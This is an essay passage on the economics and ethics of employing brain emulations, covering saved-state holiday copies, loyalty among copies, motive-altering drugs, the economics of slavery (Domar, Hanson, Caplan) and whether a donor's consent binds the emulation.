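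*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a piece of fiction set in 2040, imagines the terms that an emulation might set. Anyone may run a copy of LoadBear, the emulation, if they let it contact outsiders, give it a reasonable chance to pay off the cost of its creation, and don't torture it. It works 42 hours a week, or about twice that once software has cut its need for sleep. It spends some of its free time exploring the physical sensations of different virtual bodies. LoadBear argues that a worker who can hope only to avoid punishment will do the minimum, while one who keeps a share of the proceeds will try to produce more.

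The condition about debt matters because an employer that also owned the computer could pay the lawyer a generous wage and take it all back in rent. The lawyer would then work indefinitely for a body it could never afford.

### A worker fresh from holiday

A reader of Hanson's blog proposed a way to get a worker's best mood without paying for it every day. In the reader's scenario, an emulation rents hardware and earns barely enough to run at normal speed. It saves enough money to spend a month in a simulated paradise, followed by three weeks of training from an emulation of the motivational speaker Tony Robbins. On the night the training ends, it saves its state. Whenever a big job comes in, it runs a copy from that state and resets the copy when the job is finished, while the original carries on with its life.

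The seven-week holiday takes up about 35 working days. If the rested copy gets 10% more work done than you would, the extra work makes up for those days after 350 one-day jobs.

However, an emulation couldn't enjoy a month in paradise if its hands were numb and its food had no taste. Somebody would have to finish most of the work of simulating its body before the holiday could distract it from that project.

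A copy that knows it will be reset might work for the sake of its original, or that knowledge might cancel out the training. The copy wakes up remembering that it paid for the holiday and agreed to the terms. But it also knows that it won't keep anything it earns today, so an employer can't motivate it with a bonus or the threat of dismissal. It has to care about the original or about doing the job well.

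Much depends on how the emulation thinks of the reset. Patients under light sedation sometimes talk to their doctors and remember none of it afterwards, and few dread this. Shulman mentions a similar view, that replacing an emulation with last night's copy is no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. But a common intuition is that even an exact copy of you is not a continuation of you, according to notes of a conversation with Shulman published by Open Philanthropy (2016). An emulation with that intuition would spend the day expecting to die, and would be in a poor state to do work such as reviewing contracts.

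Some people would probably do the work anyway. Parents save money for their children even when they don't expect to live to see it spent, and a copy is at least as close to its original as a parent is to a child. An employer could also look for a donor who thinks of being reset as forgetting, and test the saved state a few times before relying on it.

In the reader's darker version, a company owns you and no original lives on. The company pays for the holiday, saves your state and uses it forever. Each copy wakes up just as cheerful, but once it understands its position, it has no original to work for. The company would have to rely on the copy's good mood or hide its position from it, as MMAcevedo's users do. Deceiving workers about whether they have a future would be wrong even if all their days were pleasant.

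The copy also never gets better at its job. It doesn't know about last month's change in the law or recognise the client it met yesterday, and it may make the same mistake in the same clause every time. If it starts out 20% more productive than its original, and the original improves by 10% a year, the original overtakes it in about two years.

Shulman's remedy is to save the copy again after it has learned what it needs. If it takes six hours to learn a client's business and one hour to review a contract, 100 copies that each learn the business and review one contract need 700 hours. If one copy learns the business and the employer then saves it and runs 100 copies from that state, the total falls to 106 hours. But the saved copy has already worked for six hours, and the effect of the holiday may have started to wear off. The employer has to choose between a fresh worker and a trained one,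 or give the trained one another holiday.

### Working for the copy family

The holiday worker serves one original. In a 2010 paper, Shulman argues that competition would favour a stronger loyalty, found in "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some members might feel that they survive as long as another copy does, while others might expect to die and accept it. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life projects and commitments.

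An emulation in a family of copies could put its assigned work first without giving up its wish for a better body, because it could trust another copy to pursue that wish. An employer could also delete each copy before a distraction grows. A numb hand might bother an emulation more each month, for example, but a copy that runs for only a day would not have time to become more bothered. Shulman proposes testing a saved state with psychological examinations and staged situations, inspecting the brain model directly, and replacing each copy before experience changes its values.

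People may not be capable of this much loyalty. In an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one reader argued that evolution has given human brains strong defences against donating their labour to an employer. Another replied that the employer might be the emulation's own family of copies, so working for it would be more like helping a relative. Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger found in 1999 that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins in a game that rewarded betrayal. But accepting deletion is a much greater sacrifice than losing points. One person who had thought about living with copies of themselves expected to decide that they had worked harder than the other copies and deserved a little extra.

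An outside employer shouldn't assume that a family of copies will be as loyal to it as they are to one another. Copies that would die for one another could also strike until the employer improved their bodies, and a threat to delete one of them would have little effect.

### Changing what the emulation wants

An employer could try to remove the lawyer's wish for better food instead of satisfying it. Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, suggests in *Superintelligence* that people could adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. He expects such drugs to be easier to develop with emulations, because researchers could run controlled experiments and reach every part of the brain directly. Hanson expects only a limited set of useful changes.

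Existing drugs can change what people want, though not always as intended. To help people with Parkinson's disease move, doctors prescribe some drugs that imitate dopamine, a brain chemical involved in movement and reward. In a 2010 study of about 3,000 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 17% of those taking these drugs had a problem with compulsive gambling, sex, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the others.

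A stimulant might help an emulated lawyer concentrate for 12 hours, but the lawyer could spend that time simulating food instead of working on contracts. Suppressing its interest in food should be easier than giving it a passion for contracts, and might be enough to get it back to work. It would be much harder to suppress a longing for its family or a fear of deletion without changing the rest of its personality.

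Shulman expects most such alterations to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. Researchers would delete the failures and build on the successes. Testing 1,000 alterations for a month each would take 83 years of emulated life, much of it lived by damaged minds. Shulman also warns that competition could force people to adopt changes that raise output but make insanity more likely.

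Bostrom doubts that a consent form would resolve all the ethical problems with this research. He worries that scruples could slow it so much that emulations become dangerously capable before anyone learns to adjust their motives, or could let less scrupulous teams take the lead. Employers might not need drugs, because selection could favour minds that like slave-like work. But according to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, it isn't obvious that emulations would be happy working all the time.

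Changing a drive isn't necessarily wrong. People already take drugs to reduce their appetite, and the lawyer might welcome something that dulled its craving for food until the engineers had finished. It would be more troubling if the employer chose the drug because it was cheaper than the engineers. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn about pressure from employers and about changes that remove the desire to reverse them. An altered lawyer might sincerely say it was happy with its new motives, even if it would have hated the idea beforehand.

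One suggestion is to let an earlier saved state of the emulation observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. For example, the unaltered emulation of a lawyer could spend a week with its altered copy before deciding. The unaltered version would need some independence from the employer, though, or the employer could keep restarting it until it approved.

Enough editing would also remove the reason for using an emulation. One online commenter argued that if bosses could easily alter emulations, they would soon prefer purpose-built systems to whole human minds. An employer who wants contracts reviewed by a system with no projects of its own can already buy that service from an AI company.

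### When would slavery pay?

The serfdom argument in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* comes from the economist Paul Krugman. Enslaving people pays only if they would earn much more as free workers than it costs to keep them alive. By 1300, Europe was so crowded that free labour was cheap, and serfdom had disappeared. In 16th-century Russia, gunpowder opened up new land by making the steppe safe from nomads. Landowners would have had to compete for scarce workers, so they tied peasants to the land instead.

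The same reasoning applies to emulations. Suppose an emulation costs $10 a year to run and another $1 to guard, and a free emulation is paid the full value of its work. The table shows how much an owner gains by enslaving an emulation if its output stays the same, and how much its output would have to change for the owner to break even.

| Free wage | Owner's yearly gain | Change in output needed to break even |
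|---|---|---|
| $100 | $89 | −89% |
| $20 | $9 | −45% |
| $11 | $0 | 0% |
| $10 | −$1 | +10% |

When a free worker earns $100, an owner would profit even from a slave who did only a fifth of the usual work. The temptation to enslave emulations is therefore greatest while wages are high, which is also when a free emulation would have the most time for its own project.

Evsey Domar proposed a version of this theory in 1970, and historians have disputed it since. The Black Death made labour scarce, yet serfdom then declined in some places and intensified in others. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, analysed 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found more coercion where labour was scarcer relative to land. One explanation for the places where serfdom declined is that scarcity also raised what serfs could earn in towns, which made coercion less attractive. An emulation locked in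 its owner's computer could not leave to work elsewhere, so scarcity would not discourage coercion in this way.

Hanson's remedy was to let wages fall close to subsistence, but one of his readers pointed out that owners would still torture emulations at that wage if torture made them more productive. In the table's last row, owners break even if torture raises output by 10%. The reader added that emulations who volunteered for torture would then outcompete those who refused.

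### Does fear make people work better?

Caplan predicts that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves, because most people, and therefore the law, wouldn't regard them as human. In another Econlib post, he expects people to treat them worse than animals and more like characters in a video game. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.

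Caplan's economic argument is that copying lets an owner find out how much slaves can do. An owner who doesn't know this has to guess at a target, and if only a tenth of the slaves can reach it, he ends up punishing the other nine-tenths. With emulations, he could run a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and demand the same from every later copy.

This could work for invoices, but a contract's flaws may not appear until the parties have a dispute five years later, so a frightened lawyer would learn to write contracts that only looked sound. The target would also stop being useful once the work changed.

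Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias with a review of research on slavery. It distinguishes full control, in which owners use pain to force particular actions, from looser arrangements. Full control suited simple work such as rowing galleys and picking cotton, while slaves with more complex jobs often had some discretion and kept part of their income. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex work. He thinks an investor would do about as well if such an emulation owed a debt as if it were enslaved, and that the debt would harm its motivation less.

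Hanson also argued that slaves had usually been a minority, about 10% in the US South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) pointed out in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that this figure is much too low. Slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. This shows that slavery can become very common where it is profitable, though much of the work there was plantation labour, which Hanson already thought suited to full control.

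Hanson and Caplan disagree most about skilled work. Hanson argued that threats of pain don't motivate the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and doubted that torture would improve their output. Caplan thought it would if such people couldn't quit, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. But Stalin also rewarded them lavishly, and they had American designs from Soviet spies. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev is a better example for Caplan, because he designed a successful bomber as a prisoner. Tupolev could hope for release, though, and he got it in 1941. Prisoners can do creative work, but neither case shows that fear improved it.

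Caplan's readers disagreed about whether unfree workers are less productive. One had employed a man on work release from prison and again after he was free, and found him less productive as a prisoner because he couldn't risk disagreeing with his boss. Another argued that slaves should produce at least as much as free workers, since an owner can offer them every reward that free workers get and can also punish them. But rewards motivate people only if they expect to receive them, and slaves can't make an owner keep his promises.

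Coercion would also give the lawyer a more urgent problem than simulating a body. It would have good reason to try to escape, or to secretly put a bad clause in a contract. Its owner could reset it before it had time to plan, but would lose what the lawyer had learned about the clients.

An employer could coerce an emulation without meaning to. As a reader of Hanson's blog pointed out, we consider someone a slave if another person will kill them for refusing to work. An idle emulation would die because somebody switched it off, not because it starved like a poor person without a job. An employer could avoid threatening to switch it off by promising to store it safely or run it slowly if it stopped working.

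### Does the donor's consent bind the emulation?

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports Sandberg's view that a human emulation could plausibly have a mind and moral rights. If we extend the analogy to people, an employer shouldn't do to an emulation what it couldn't do to the donor. That would rule out threats and secret drugging, but it is less helpful for resets, which have no close human equivalent.

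Suppose the donor signed a contract to work for five years after the scan. The emulation remembers signing it, and we generally hold people to promises they remember making. But the donor couldn't have known how the new body would feel, and the payment might have gone to the donor's family. Courts rarely force even ordinary people to return to jobs they've quit, and volunteers can withdraw from medical research at any time. So even if the donor's consent justified creating the emulation, it wouldn't justify forcing it to keep working.

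Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that nobody should use a digital mind for work without its informed consent, if it is capable of consenting. They add that consent may not be enough, especially if someone has engineered the consent or if one unusually compliant person can be copied into a huge exploited class. *Digital Minds*, a post about research on such minds, raises the possibility of a moral tragedy even if the minds, which it calls "willing thralls", agree enthusiastically.

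A saved state makes consent even less reliable. LoadBear's terms require its permission for any reset, and permission it gives while drunk doesn't count. An employer who always asks on the morning after a holiday also takes advantage of a mood. It would be fairer to ask on an ordinary afternoon, after the emulation has worked for a few months and knows what the job is like.

### Must a decent body come first?

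Sandberg has warned that emulations would have no guarantee of a body of their own, according to Gizmodo. Bostrom and Shulman think people should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. They don't say what kind of body an emulation should have, but their view suggests that an adequate one, free of severe pain, should be ready before the emulation first wakes up, whether or not anyone wants it to work.

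The makers couldn't wait for a convincing simulated body before waking the emulation, because they would need its reports to finish the body. An employer could withhold work until the body was finished, but that might also be unkind. An emulation with a numb hand might prefer reviewing contracts to spending all day discussing the hand with engineers. It would be better to make work optional while the repairs continue, and to let the emulation pause itself if it finds its condition unbearable.

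Bostrom and Shulman also suggest preserving the states of some early AI systems so that society can compensate them later. An early emulation that had worked in a poor body could then receive a better one. But that wouldn't excuse leaving it numb when a remedy was already available, and the emulation would have to trust somebody to keep its saved state and eventually restart it.
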